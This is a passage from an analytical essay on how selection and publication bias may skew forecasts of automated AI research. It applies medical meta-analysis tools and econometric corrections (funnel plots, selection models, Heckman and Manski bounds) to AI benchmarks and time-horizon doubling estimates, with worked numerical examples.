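Selection also affects who makes forecasts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter AI research, and even more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Unlike the mechanisms above, this would make their predictions too early, for reasons unrelated to what they know.

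In a collection of older predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and people outside the field gave even later dates. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 predictions from 2000 or later, so any bias they shared would strongly affect the average.

AI Impacts also argues that most of the error should be in the smaller, self-selected group. If one person in ten becomes an AGI researcher, and these researchers expect AGI 20 years earlier than everyone else, the overall average is only 2 years earlier than the majority's view. The researchers' forecasts are then 18 years too early compared with that average. This assumes that both groups are equally well informed. If the researchers know more, their earlier dates may be more accurate, and AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise is hard to rule out.

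The idea is still plausible, but little evidence today supports a bias of decades. The AI Digest survey recruited mainly through the organisation's newsletter and posts on X, and its respondents had the early timelines that the argument predicts. Yet they did not overestimate benchmark progress, and they greatly underestimated revenue. This is some evidence against a general tendency to expect too much, though predictions one year ahead can't test beliefs about full automation. Modern forecasts also use explicit models, which leave less room for general optimism, though forecasters still have to choose numbers such as the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's engineers.

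In the forecasts that accompanied *AI 2027*, FutureSearch's professional forecasters gave a median four or five years later than Lifland's and Jurkovic's. Self-selection would produce a gap in that direction, but this one is far smaller than two decades, and it may exist only because the professional forecasters knew less about AI.

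## Detecting missing evidence with publication-bias methods

Medical researchers have spent decades developing methods to detect missing evidence. In one well-known case, they could check their methods against the missing studies, which a regulator had kept.

To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the ones that failed. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's file on 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with what journals had published about them.

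| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs' average advantage over placebo was 32% larger in the journals (0.41 standard deviations) than in the FDA's file (0.31). For individual drugs, the difference ranged from 11% to 69%.

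Some of the published trials were also misreported. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers the same trials and 31 newer ones. Ten negative trials were published as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one, which nobody could have discovered from the articles alone.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. The inflation was 0.05 standard deviations, half the earlier figure, and the share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully had risen from 11% to 47%. Rules on registering trials and reporting their results had taken effect in the meantime, but 30 trials are too few to show how much of the improvement was due to the rules.

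### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

Usually no such file exists, so statisticians have to look for signs of missing studies in the published ones. A *funnel plot* has one dot per study, with the estimated effect on the horizontal axis and the most precise studies at the top. Estimates from small studies vary more than estimates from large ones, so a complete set should look like a symmetrical upside-down funnel.

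Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and journals publish only significant benefits, meaning effects more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. A large study with a standard error of 0.05 needs an estimate of at least 0.10 to be published, and nearly all such studies will get one. A small study with a standard error of 0.3 needs at least 0.59, so every published small study reports at least about three times the true effect. The lower left of the funnel plot is empty because small studies with low estimates were never published.

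Egger's regression, from 1997, turns this into a test. For a study with estimate *x* and standard error σ, it fits the line

$$\frac{x}{\sigma}=\beta_0+\beta_1\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

If nothing is missing and a study's size is unrelated to the true effect it measures, β₀ is zero and β₁ is the average effect. A β₀ far from zero means small studies report systematically different effects from large ones.

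Small studies can find larger effects than large ones without publication bias. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues give the example of magnesium treatment after a heart attack in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*. Small trials found a large benefit, but a very large trial found none. Many of the small trials' results were not significant, so a preference for significant results can't fully explain the difference. Poor methods in the small trials or changes in standard care might explain it.

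Sterne and colleagues advise against these tests when there are fewer than ten studies or when the studies have similar standard errors. Even with more data, the tests often miss real bias, and it is unclear how well they work outside randomised trials.

### Trim-and-fill

Trim-and-fill is meant to fill in the missing studies. It removes the most extreme studies on the crowded side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, and estimates their centre. It then puts the removed studies back, along with an invented mirror image of each.

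The method works only if the complete set of studies would have been symmetrical. *Antidepressant activity of anti-cytokine treatment*, a review of whether anti-inflammatory drugs relieve depression, applied it to a group of non-randomised trials, and the method added four supposedly missing studies. The asymmetry disappeared when the reviewers looked at a single class of drug, so those four studies may never have existed.

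### The p-curve and tests for too many successes

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The *p-curve*, which Uri Simonsohn and others introduced in 2014, is the distribution of only the significant p-values. If there is no effect, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so a fifth of them are below 0.01. If there is an effect and each study had a 50% chance of detecting it, about 54% of them are below 0.01. A cluster just below 0.05 suggests that researchers tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

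The method uses only significant results, so missing insignificant ones don't affect it, but it also can't show whether any are missing. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) lists the lack of a test for publication bias among the method's limits. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that selective reporting can be undetectable, so a smooth curve is not evidence that results were reported honestly. It also proves that no test can detect slight selective reporting if the true effects vary enough.

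Another approach is to check whether the published trials report too many successes. The older antidepressant trials had a median of about 148 patients. If half of them got the drug and its true effect was 0.41, as the published results implied, a trial of that size would find a significant benefit about 70% of the time. That predicts about 36 successes in 51 published trials, but the journals reported 48. This is a rough calculation, since the trials varied in size and many tested several doses. It probably understates the excess, because it uses the inflated published effect.

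This test would have signalled a problem even without the FDA's file, because there were dozens of similar trials, a clear definition of success and a way to calculate how often a trial should succeed.

### Selection models

A *selection model* describes the filter itself. Let *z* be a study's result in standard errors from zero, and *p*(*z*) the probability that a study with that result reaches publication. Then

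$$f_{\text{published}}(z)\;\propto\;f_{\text{true}}(z)\cdot p(z)$$

where *f*_true is the distribution of all results, published or not. Models by Larry Hedges and others from around 1990 give *p* one value for each range of p-values, such as below and above 0.05, and assume a particular shape for the distribution of true effects. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2019, showed how to estimate *p* without assuming its shape or that of the true effects.

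One publication-bias method uses replications. Suppose researchers run 200 studies, and journals publish every statistically significant result but only a tenth of the rest. Someone later repeats each published study in the same way.

| Original result | Repeat | Studies run | Studies published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Significant | 60 | 60 |
| Significant | Not significant | 40 | 40 |
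| Not significant | Significant | 40 | 4 |
| Not significant | Not significant | 60 | 6 |

A study and its repeat are interchangeable, so without selection the two middle rows would be equal. In the published set they are 40 and 4, so an insignificant result is a tenth as likely to be published as a significant one. Counting each published insignificant result ten times gives 100 significant and 100 insignificant results, which lowers the share of significant results from 91% to the true 50%.

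If nobody has repeated the studies, a jump in the distribution of z-statistics can reveal selective publication. Without selection, results should be about as common just above 1.96 as just below it. If a literature has 60 results in a narrow band above 1.96 and 20 in a band of the same width below it, results above the threshold were about three times as likely to be published. Andrews and Kasy also compare studies with different standard errors, assuming that precise and imprecise studies measure similar true effects.

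They estimated that significant results in experimental economics and psychology were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. In studies of minimum wages, significant job losses were about 3 times as likely to be published as insignificant results. In studies of deworming children, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published than significant ones, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no selection.

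Both methods give only relative probabilities. If journals published half as many studies of every type, the published distribution would look the same, so the model can't show how many studies are missing in total.

### How the tools did on the drug trials

Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, put the published antidepressant trials on one funnel plot and found severe asymmetry. They extended the regression line to a hypothetical trial with no sampling error, which gave an effect close to the FDA's. The trim-and-fill estimate was further from the FDA's, according to extracts from that study in Palmer, Peters and colleagues' *Contour enhanced funnel plots for meta-analysis* (2009).

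Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, got worse results from the same trials. They analysed the drugs separately but assumed the bias worked similarly for all of them. None of the 12 funnel plots looked asymmetrical.

| Effect compared with placebo | FDA file | Journals | Journals, regression | Journals, selection model |
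|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Mirtazapine | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Simple average of the 12 drugs | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The regression overcorrected so much that its average was further from the FDA's figure than the uncorrected journal estimate was. It removed nearly all of fluoxetine's effect, although every fluoxetine trial had been published. The selection model did much better on average, but Trinquart and colleagues had to supply their own guesses about how likely small and large trials were to be published. Both models' estimates were very uncertain.

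These trials were close to ideal for such methods because there were 51 of them, all comparing similar drugs with placebo and measuring the same outcome. The evidence on AI has few of these advantages.

### A funnel for AI doubling times

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the closest thing to a collection of comparable studies. It estimates time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Only percentage scores had been published for most of them, so METR inferred the time horizons from those scores and from estimates of how long the tasks take people.

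| Domain | Doubling time | Basis for task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | About 3 months | Estimates based on the exam's three-hour limit |
| METR's original software and research tasks | About 4 months since 2024 | Timed attempts by people, for most tasks |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | Between 2 and 6 months | One researcher's typical times on similar problems |
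| Using a computer through its screen (OSWorld) | Similar to the rows above | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | About 20 months | Distance between human interventions, at assumed speeds |

If people are more likely to build, keep or report benchmarks that show fast progress, the least precise estimates in a funnel plot should mostly show fast progress. Imprecise estimates that happened to show slow progress would be missing.

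There are only nine estimates, fewer than the minimum of ten that Sterne and colleagues recommend, and they are not independent. Many models were scored on several of the tests, so one unusually good model steepens several trends at once, and some of the tests contain similar tasks. If the errors in the nine doubling times had a correlation of 0.5, their average would be about as precise as the average of 1.8 independent estimates.

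There is also no single rate of progress for the estimates to scatter around. Driving may really improve more slowly than contest mathematics, which would make the plot lopsided even if nothing were missing. Trim-and-fill can go badly wrong in this case. If it treated driving as the study without a counterpart and reflected its doubling time of 20 months around a centre of 4, it would add a hypothetical benchmark with an absurd doubling time of minus 12 months. If progress were measured in doublings per year, the added benchmark would have a doubling time of 2.2 months, which would suggest that the missing evidence is about fast progress.

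Rough measurement can also make progress look faster. METR re-estimated some horizons using only overall scores, ignoring its detailed data, and found faster growth on three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science questions and programming. The mathematics result was probably due to missing scores for early 2024 models. The other two arose because the method assumes the same relationship between task length and difficulty everywhere. A funnel plot of these estimates would skew towards fast progress even if nobody had hidden slow results.

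Methods that rely on statistical significance don't fit this evidence either. Researchers don't withhold a benchmark because the p-value for its doubling time is above 0.05, so there is no threshold at which to look for a jump in the number of published results. Almost every trend in AI scores is significantly different from zero, so a p-curve of them would show only that AI is improving. A test for too many successes would require knowing how often benchmarks should show fast progress, which is the question in dispute.

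METR considers it plausible that people choose benchmark domains where they expect progress soon, which would bias the collection towards fast domains. Driving was the only domain with data from real use instead of a benchmark, and it had the slowest growth. This is consistent with that bias, but one domain is very little evidence. METR notes that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, and that Tesla drivers may switch the system on only where they know it works well.

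### Selective scores

The same tools are more promising for a narrower question, whether companies publish only their better scores. The previous record acts as a rough threshold, because a company has more reason to announce a score that beats it than one that falls just short. If announced scores were much more common just above the previous record than just below it, that would suggest selective publication but would not prove it, because developers may keep working until they beat the record.

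Counting wins is less informative. Suppose a company's launch table shows its new model beating a rival on all 20 benchmarks. If the true lead on each is one standard error, and the errors are independent, the model should win about 17, and the chance of winning all 20 is 3%. But if the true lead is two standard errors, the chance is 63%. An outsider who doesn't know the true lead can't tell whether the company left out some losses.

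Repeating the tests is better, as with Andrews and Kasy's replications. If an independent group reran the tests behind 40 announced scores under the same conditions, about 20 scores should come out lower and 20 higher. If 30 came out lower, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce 30 or more lower scores only about one time in a thousand. Reporting the best of many private tries would produce this pattern. The conditions have to match because giving the model a smaller budget or weaker tools in the rerun would produce it too.

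### Unpublished results and tests nobody built

All these methods look for missing results from studies that somebody did. Cochrane (2021), an organisation that produces medical reviews, has a framework for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence, which covers unpublished studies and results missing from the reports of known studies. Results can also go missing before anyone writes them up, although the data still exist. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites research finding that, in social-science experiments, strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up and 40 points more likely to be published.

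Much of the missing evidence about automated AI research does not exist anywhere. Adding a second filter to the selection model makes the difference clear. Let *g*(*k*) be the share of AI research made up of tasks of type *k*, and *m*(*k*) the probability that someone builds a test for that type. Then

$$f_{\text{published}}(k,z)\;\propto\;g(k)\,m(k)\,f_{\text{true}}(z\mid k)\,p(z)$$

Selection models estimate *p*. If *m*(*k*) is zero for work such as choosing a research team's goals, the published set contains no results about that work to give extra weight to.

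In the earlier example, the benchmark average was 80% and the true average was 50%. If every evaluator published every result, funnel plots, reruns and selection models would correctly show no publication bias, but the published average would still be 80%.

| What is missing | Example in AI | How someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A result that outsiders know exists | Evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment | Ask for it, or have someone with access compare it with the public evidence |
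| A result that outsiders don't know exists | Scores for Meta's private variants before Llama 4 | Compare publications with a complete list of tests, or rerun the announced scores |
| An unfavourable outcome of a published test | A score under a less flattering setting | Compare the report with the plan for the test |
| A result that nobody has produced | Performance at choosing a research team's goals | Compare existing tests with a list of the work |

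Of the ideas from medicine, the direct comparison Turner and colleagues made carries over best, because it needs no assumption about the shape of a funnel plot or the cause of the bias. A complete register of AI evaluations would make the same comparison possible, and so would an outside evaluator with access to a company's private results. The comparison might not show that the public evidence is too favourable, since the estimated acceleration went up when METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

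Even the FDA's file has this limit. It includes the trials that drug companies ran to get approval, but not trials that were never funded. For AI research, the comparison also needs a list of the tasks that make up the work, such as Epoch AI's. Matching that list against existing benchmarks would show which tasks have no test, but somebody would have to build those tests to find out how well AI does the tasks.

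## Correcting a forecast for selection

A forecaster can estimate how far selection bias has shifted a forecast date even before the missing tests exist. Statisticians use each of the five tools below in other fields, but nobody appears to have combined them to correct a forecast of automated AI research. The procedure is therefore a proposal, and the numbers in its examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

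### Reweighting the measured tasks

The simplest correction replaces the benchmark's mix of tasks with the mix in real research:

$$\hat\mu=\sum_k g_k\,\bar y_k$$

Here *g* is the share of research hours that goes to work of type *k*, and *ȳ* is AI's average success rate on measured tasks of that type. Take a benchmark like this:

| Kind of work | Share of benchmark | Share of research hours | AI success rate |
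|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| Running experiments | 20% | 25% | 60% |
| Interpreting results | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Choosing questions | 0% | 25% | Unknown |

The benchmark average is 72%. In the real mix of work, the three measured kinds contribute 47 points, and choosing questions, which the benchmark doesn't measure, contributes between 0 and 25. The true success rate is therefore between 47% and 72%, and it equals the benchmark average only if AI never fails at choosing questions.

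Dividing the 47 points by the 75% of the work that has tests gives a single estimate of 63%, but this assumes AI chooses questions as well as it does the rest of the work, which nobody has measured. Reweighting also can't correct for selection within a category, for example if the coding tasks are all easy to check.

Even when every kind of work has some tests, reweighting reduces precision. If a benchmark has 90 coding tasks and 10 interpretation tasks, but real work is split evenly between the two, the ten interpretation tasks get half the weight. The reweighted average is then about as precise as an average over 36 tasks. The weights also need regular updates, because people's hours shift towards whatever AI does badly.

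### Subtracting the gap in a double-scored sample

A double-scored sample helps with a different problem, a grading program that is more generous or stricter than an expert. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. For an average score, the calculation is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

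The first term is the average automatic score *f* over *N* outputs. The second is the average difference between the expert's grade *y* and the automatic score over *n* other outputs that have both.

Suppose a model passes the automatic tests on 60% of 500 tasks, with a standard error of 2.2 points. METR's study of maintainers found an average gap of about 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Subtracting that gap from 60% gives 36%. If the two samples are independent, the combined standard error is √(2.2² + 2.7²), or about 3.5 points, and the 95% interval is about 29% to 43%.

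If the 500 tasks were SWE-bench Verified, the samples would not be independent, because METR's 95 issues come from it. An unusually easy set of 95 would raise both the pass rate and the gap, since only work that passes can lose points in review. The errors would then partly cancel, so 3.5 is probably slightly too high an estimate of the sampling error. It also doesn't include the uncertainty in METR's human baseline.

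The 36% also depends on that baseline, because METR scaled the maintainers' scores so that human work the projects had already accepted would get 100%. A forecaster who wants the share of AI changes that maintainers would accept should subtract the unscaled gap of 34.9 points, which leaves about 25%.

Subtracting a fixed gap of about 24 points works only for models similar to those METR reviewed, whose automatic scores averaged about 57%. A model that scores 20% would get an impossible −4%. A model that scores 90% would get 66%, whereas multiplying by the average ratio of 58% would give it 52%. Leading models had passed 80% by the end of 2025, so the choice between subtracting and multiplying now matters a lot.

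The two samples must also come from the same population, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states. METR's 95 issues represent SWE-bench Verified fairly well, because models' automatic pass rates on them were close to those on all 500 issues. They are less representative of larger coding tasks. The human fixes in that sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier study, where none of the 15 attempts was acceptable. The 24-point gap is therefore a reasonable correction for the rest of SWE-bench Verified but a doubtful one for large software projects, and it does not apply to choosing research questions.

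Automatic scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in an open-source change can be too strict, because developers wrote them for one particular solution. Experts should therefore grade some of the failures too. At the rate METR found, one issue in 27, this correction would raise a 60% score by only one or two points.

### How much expert time the cheap scores save

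*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula in which a number λ sets how much the cheap scores count. The result is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap scores are biased. The formula matches the calculation above when λ = 1 and uses only the experts' grades when λ = 0.

According to *PPI++* (2023), the original method can be less precise than using the expert grades alone when the cheap scores are inaccurate, and choosing λ from the data avoids nearly all of that loss. With unlimited cheap scores and the best λ, *n* expert grades give the same precision as *n*/(1 − *r*²) expert grades alone, where *r* is the correlation between the cheap scores and the expert grades.

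In the example, if experts accept 36% of the work and reject everything that fails the tests, the correlation *r* is about 0.61, so 100 expert grades are worth about 160. That is a useful saving, but most of the expert grading still has to be paid for. If *r* were 0.3, 100 grades would be worth only 110. The correlation is likely to be lower in research than in coding, so the method will probably save less in research, where expert grades cost more.

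To adjust a predicted date, a forecaster has to convert the gap in points into a gap in time horizons. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* notes that measured horizons grow roughly exponentially with the total score on METR's tasks, so a difference in points corresponds to a ratio between horizons. On a curve as steep as the one in METR's original data, a fall from 60% to 36% on tasks of a given length corresponds to a horizon about a third as long. This threefold difference is close to Greenblatt's guess of two to three times for work inside AI companies, but it comes from small software fixes, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

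### Modelling the selection

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection bias as the result of a variable missing from the equation, and tested a simple correction on women's labour supply. In the standard illustration, an economist sees wages only for women who have jobs. Women who could earn more may be more likely to take a job, so the average observed wage can be higher than the average that all women could earn.

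Heckman's approach uses two equations. Applied to AI, the first predicts whether a task has a test (*S* = 1), and the second predicts AI's performance *y*:

$$S=1\ \text{if}\ \gamma z+u>0,\qquad y=\beta x+\varepsilon$$

The letters *z* and *x* stand for known features of the task, and *u* and ε for everything else. If *u* and ε follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, where *u* has a standard deviation of 1, then for measured tasks

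$$E[y\mid S=1]=\beta x+\rho\,\sigma_\varepsilon\,\frac{\phi(\gamma z)}{\Phi(\gamma z)}$$

where φ is the normal density, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of ε. The last term is the selection bias. An analyst first estimates each task's chance of having a test, then calculates the fraction φ/Φ and includes it when estimating performance.

If a kind of task has a 40% chance of having a test, the fraction is about 0.97. If unexplained performance also has a standard deviation of 20 points and ρ is 0.5, AI will do about 10 points better on the measured tasks than on all tasks of that kind.

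To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether a task has a test but not how well AI does the task. Otherwise the estimate depends almost entirely on assuming a normal distribution. How easy a task is to check, the obvious candidate, doesn't meet this condition because companies also train their models on tasks that are easy to check. The existence of a public dataset fails for the same reason.

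A better approach would be for a funder to list kinds of research work and draw at random which ones get money for a new test. The draw would affect which tasks are measured without directly affecting how well AI performs on them, at least until companies trained on the new tests. If every funded test were completed, the tested tasks would be a random sample, and a simple average of the results would be enough. Heckman's model would be useful if some tests were abandoned, probably those for the tasks that were hardest to grade. Even then, a list of about sixty tasks, like Epoch AI's, would give a very imprecise estimate.

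### Bounding what nobody has measured

If nobody can model the selection, a forecaster can instead work out what the data imply without any assumption about it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the method, which Manski has developed since 1989. If AI succeeds at a share *m* of the measured work, and the measured work is a share *p* of the total, the true success rate satisfies

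$$pm\ \le\ E[y]\ \le\ pm+(1-p)$$

The lower limit on AI's overall success rate assumes it fails at all unmeasured work, and the upper limit assumes it succeeds at all of it. With 80% success on 40% of the work, the limits are 32% and 92%. The 60-point gap is the share of work that hasn't been measured, so testing more of the kinds of tasks already measured would not reduce it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that this problem is separate from the uncertainty of a small sample.

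Adding assumptions narrows the range:

| Assumption about the unmeasured 60% | Success rate on all the work |
|---|---|
| None | 32% to 92% |
| AI does no better there than on measured work | 32% to 80% |
| AI succeeds at 20% to 50% of it | 44% to 62% |
| AI does equally well there | 80% |

Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible answers, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility". Forecasters make the assumption in the last row when they treat a benchmark as typical of research. Manski considers assumptions of this kind rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. The assumption in the second row is easier to defend because companies train on checkable work, but AI's poor results on complex inference code show that it could also fail.

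Many statisticians find such bounds too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that William Cochran, an expert on survey sampling, tried them in the 1950s and gave them up for this reason. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) objects instead that researchers who report only bounds leave out things they know. For example, a model that succeeds at 80% of the measured coding and 80% of the measured analysis can have the same overall bounds as one that succeeds at 100% of the coding and 60% of the analysis, but the second is much closer to automating coding. Forecasters should therefore publish the individual results with the bounds.

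Combining several sets of data can give a narrower range. In Manski's example, three doctors' records put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must be between 50% and 60%. Three AI companies could combine bounds from their own research this way if a model would do equally well at each company. That assumption is questionable because their codebases and projects differ, and it must be false if the companies' true ranges do not overlap.

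For dates, however, the method gives no upper limit. A success rate can't go below zero, but the time horizon on unmeasured work could be a thousand times shorter than the benchmark horizon, or could stop growing, so without assumptions the milestone could arrive at any time or never. A forecaster who wants a date has to assume some limit on the gap between the two horizons.

### How strong selection would have to be

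One way to choose that limit is to work backwards and ask how large the gap would have to be to change a decision. The time remaining until a milestone is

$$T=d\left(\log_2\frac{M}{h}+\log_2 G\right)-L$$

*M* is the horizon needed for the milestone, *h* is today's benchmark horizon, and *G* is how many times shorter today's horizon is on real research than on the benchmark. *d* is the doubling time on real research, and *L* is the lead, in months, of unreleased models over public ones.

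The earlier example had a benchmark horizon of 16 hours, a milestone of 167 hours and a doubling time of 4 months. With no correction (*G* = 1 and *L* = 0), the milestone is 13.5 months away. Suppose a government would change its plans if the milestone were 36 months away instead. These combinations would delay it that long:

| Horizon on real research is shorter by a factor of | Doubling time on real research |
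|---|---|
| 1 (no gap) | 10.6 months |
| 3 | 7.2 months |
| 10 | 5.4 months |
| 49 | 4 months |

A constant 49-fold gap is larger than any estimate based on companies' real work. Naam's factors of 33 and 41 come closest, but they apply at 80% success, where the data are weakest. A doubling time of 10.6 months with no level gap also looks unlikely, because OpenAI's data on its own research suggest one of about five months at 50% success.

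Moderate combinations of the two corrections are harder to rule out. If real research had a threefold level gap and the 6.8-month doubling time of METR's original trend, the milestone would be about 34 months away. A forecaster who tested each correction separately would greatly overestimate how secure the forecast is.

### Calculating a corrected date

A corrected forecast needs an estimate for each of these inputs. Suppose *G* is 2.5, the middle of Greenblatt's range. That adds 5.3 months to the forecast, bringing it to 18.8 months. If unreleased models are three months ahead, the forecast falls to 15.8 months, which cancels more than half of the first correction. If, in addition, the horizon on real research doubles every 6 months instead of every 4, the forecast becomes 25.2 months.

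The evidence doesn't justify a single value for any of these inputs, so the forecaster should give several values and their probabilities. The table below keeps the three-month lead and shows the months remaining for each combination:

| Level gap | Doubling every 4 months (50% likely) | Every 6 months (35%) | Every 8 months (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times (25% likely) | 11.8 | 19.2 | 26.6 |
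| 2.5 times (50%) | 15.8 | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| 5 times (25%) | 19.8 | 31.2 | 42.6 |

If the level gap and the doubling time are independent, the probability of each cell is the product of its row and column probabilities. The median is then about 20 months, and the milestone has a 59% chance of arriving within two years and a 4% chance of taking more than three. A computer can do the same with thousands of random draws from smooth distributions, and can also vary the lead and the milestone.

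However, the assumption that the gap and the growth rate are independent is doubtful. If the work is much harder for AI than the benchmark because nobody can grade the work, AI may also improve at it more slowly. If the largest gaps always went with the slowest growth, and the probability of each gap and each growth rate stayed the same, the chance of a wait of more than three years would rise from 4% to 15%.

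All the doubling times in this table are at least as long as the benchmark's. A forecaster who expects AI to catch up on judgement should include shorter doubling times. With a doubling time of 3 months and a 2.5-fold gap, the milestone would be 11.1 months away, sooner than in the uncorrected forecast.

### Correcting for the same thing twice

Many published forecasts already include some allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real work, so the forecaster has to start from the raw trend or remove the old allowance before adding a new one. If a published forecast of 20 months includes 6 months for messy tasks, removing those 6 and adding 5.3 for a 2.5-fold gap gives 19.3 months. Adding the 5.3 without removing the 6 would give 25.3 months.

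An allowance for selection can be hard to spot when it is part of the milestone. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI needs a benchmark horizon of 2,000 hours to do real projects of 167 hours, because benchmark tasks are tidier. The forecaster has already assumed a 12-fold level gap, which adds about 14 months to the forecast. Lifland's ten-year threshold for a superhuman coder may include such an allowance, so anyone correcting that forecast would first need to know how much of the ten years is allowance.

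Evidence from inside companies needs different corrections. If the starting horizon comes from unreleased models, *L* should be zero, which changes 15.8 months back to 18.8. A forecast based on staff estimates of uplift should not get the benchmark correction, because no grading program produced those estimates. It may instead need a correction for people overestimating how much AI helps them.

Estimates of the gap can also overlap. If the threefold gap from the maintainer study and Greenblatt's factor of about 2.5 measure the same thing, multiplying them would make the forecast date about 6 months too late.

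### Saks's Deflated Capability Forecast

The closest published attempt at a general correction is *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who builds trading algorithms. Saks argues that forecasts of advanced AI resemble trading strategies that look good on past data only because someone tried many and reported the best one. Forecasters also choose among many possible models, and Saks thinks their stated intervals are too narrow because the intervals don't account for that choice.

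The proposed correction, the Deflated Capability Forecast, has three steps. The first estimates how many models the forecaster could have tried, and widens the interval and moves it later accordingly. The second adds a penalty for overfitting, but Saks has no data for it and leaves it at zero. The third widens the interval by another 20% and adds about four months for regulation, such as European approval rules. Saks applied the method to four forecasts, including Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*:

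| Forecast | Assumed number of models tried | Widening from first step | Widening from all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 36 | 1.28 times | 1.54 times |
| Cotra, 2020 | 35 | 1.28 times | 1.53 times |
| Cotra, 2022 | 73 | 1.45 times | 1.73 times |
| Davidson, 2023 | 222 | 1.69 times | 2.02 times |

These differences are weak evidence of the quality of the forecasts. Saks assumed the same performance figure (2.5) and record length (12) for all four, so the widening depends only on the estimated number of models. For Aschenbrenner, that estimate is the geometric midpoint of a range from 7 to 189.

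Before calculating anything, Saks predicted that the first step would widen Aschenbrenner's interval by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285. Saks reports the failure prominently and blames an overconfident guess rather than the method. In all the worked examples, the first step multiplies the width by 1 + *d*, where *d* is one minus a probability. That factor can't exceed 2, so with this formula the prediction would have failed for any forecast. Saks had therefore misjudged the formula, and the test could not establish whether the corrected intervals are any good. Saks acknowledges that nobody has checked them against real outcomes.

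The method can also move a forecast a long way for questionable reasons. Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was about 2052, but the corrected median is 2075. More than half of that shift occurs because Saks starts from the midpoint of Cotra's range, 2031 to 2100, instead of the published median. Saks also treats that range as a 95% interval, though it runs only from Cotra's 10th percentile to roughly the 80th.

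The third step is mostly irrelevant to automated AI research, because a company can use an AI model in its own research long before regulators approve it for aircraft or hospitals. The first step addresses a real problem, but it doesn't correct for the selection of tasks. A forecaster who chose a single forecasting model in advance would have nothing to deflate, but could still fit that model to a benchmark that covers only checkable work.

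A forecaster can allow for the choice of model more simply by publishing the result from every reasonable version. In the 13.5-month example, a doubling time of 3.6 months from recent data gives a result of 12 months, and a doubling time of 6.8 months from the older trend gives 23. Readers can see that range without accepting an estimate of how many models the forecaster might have tried.

### Whose assumptions go into the correction

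These corrections give forecasters a lot of freedom. One forecaster could take the low end of Greenblatt's range, a gap of 2 times, and the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and with the three-month lead get about 13 months. Another could take Naam's gap of 33 times and a doubling time of 6 months, and get about 48 months. Both could cite published evidence and still end up with the date they already believed in. Manski lists choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion among the common causes of false certainty in policy research.

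This is a strong objection to presenting any corrected date as objective, but a much weaker argument for leaving the date uncorrected, because an uncorrected forecast also makes assumptions. Such a forecast sets the level gap to 1, applies the benchmark's doubling time to all of research, and leaves out unreleased models. Few forecasters would defend all three assumptions if asked about each separately.

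Forecasters can limit their own influence on the corrected date by choosing the inputs before calculating it, and by publishing the uncorrected date next to it. They can also ask someone who disagrees with them to choose a second set of inputs. If the two sets of inputs give corrected dates that are far apart, a reader can swap one input at a time to see whether the disagreement is mainly about today's gap or about how fast AI is improving at the work nobody measures.

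## Changing which evidence gets produced

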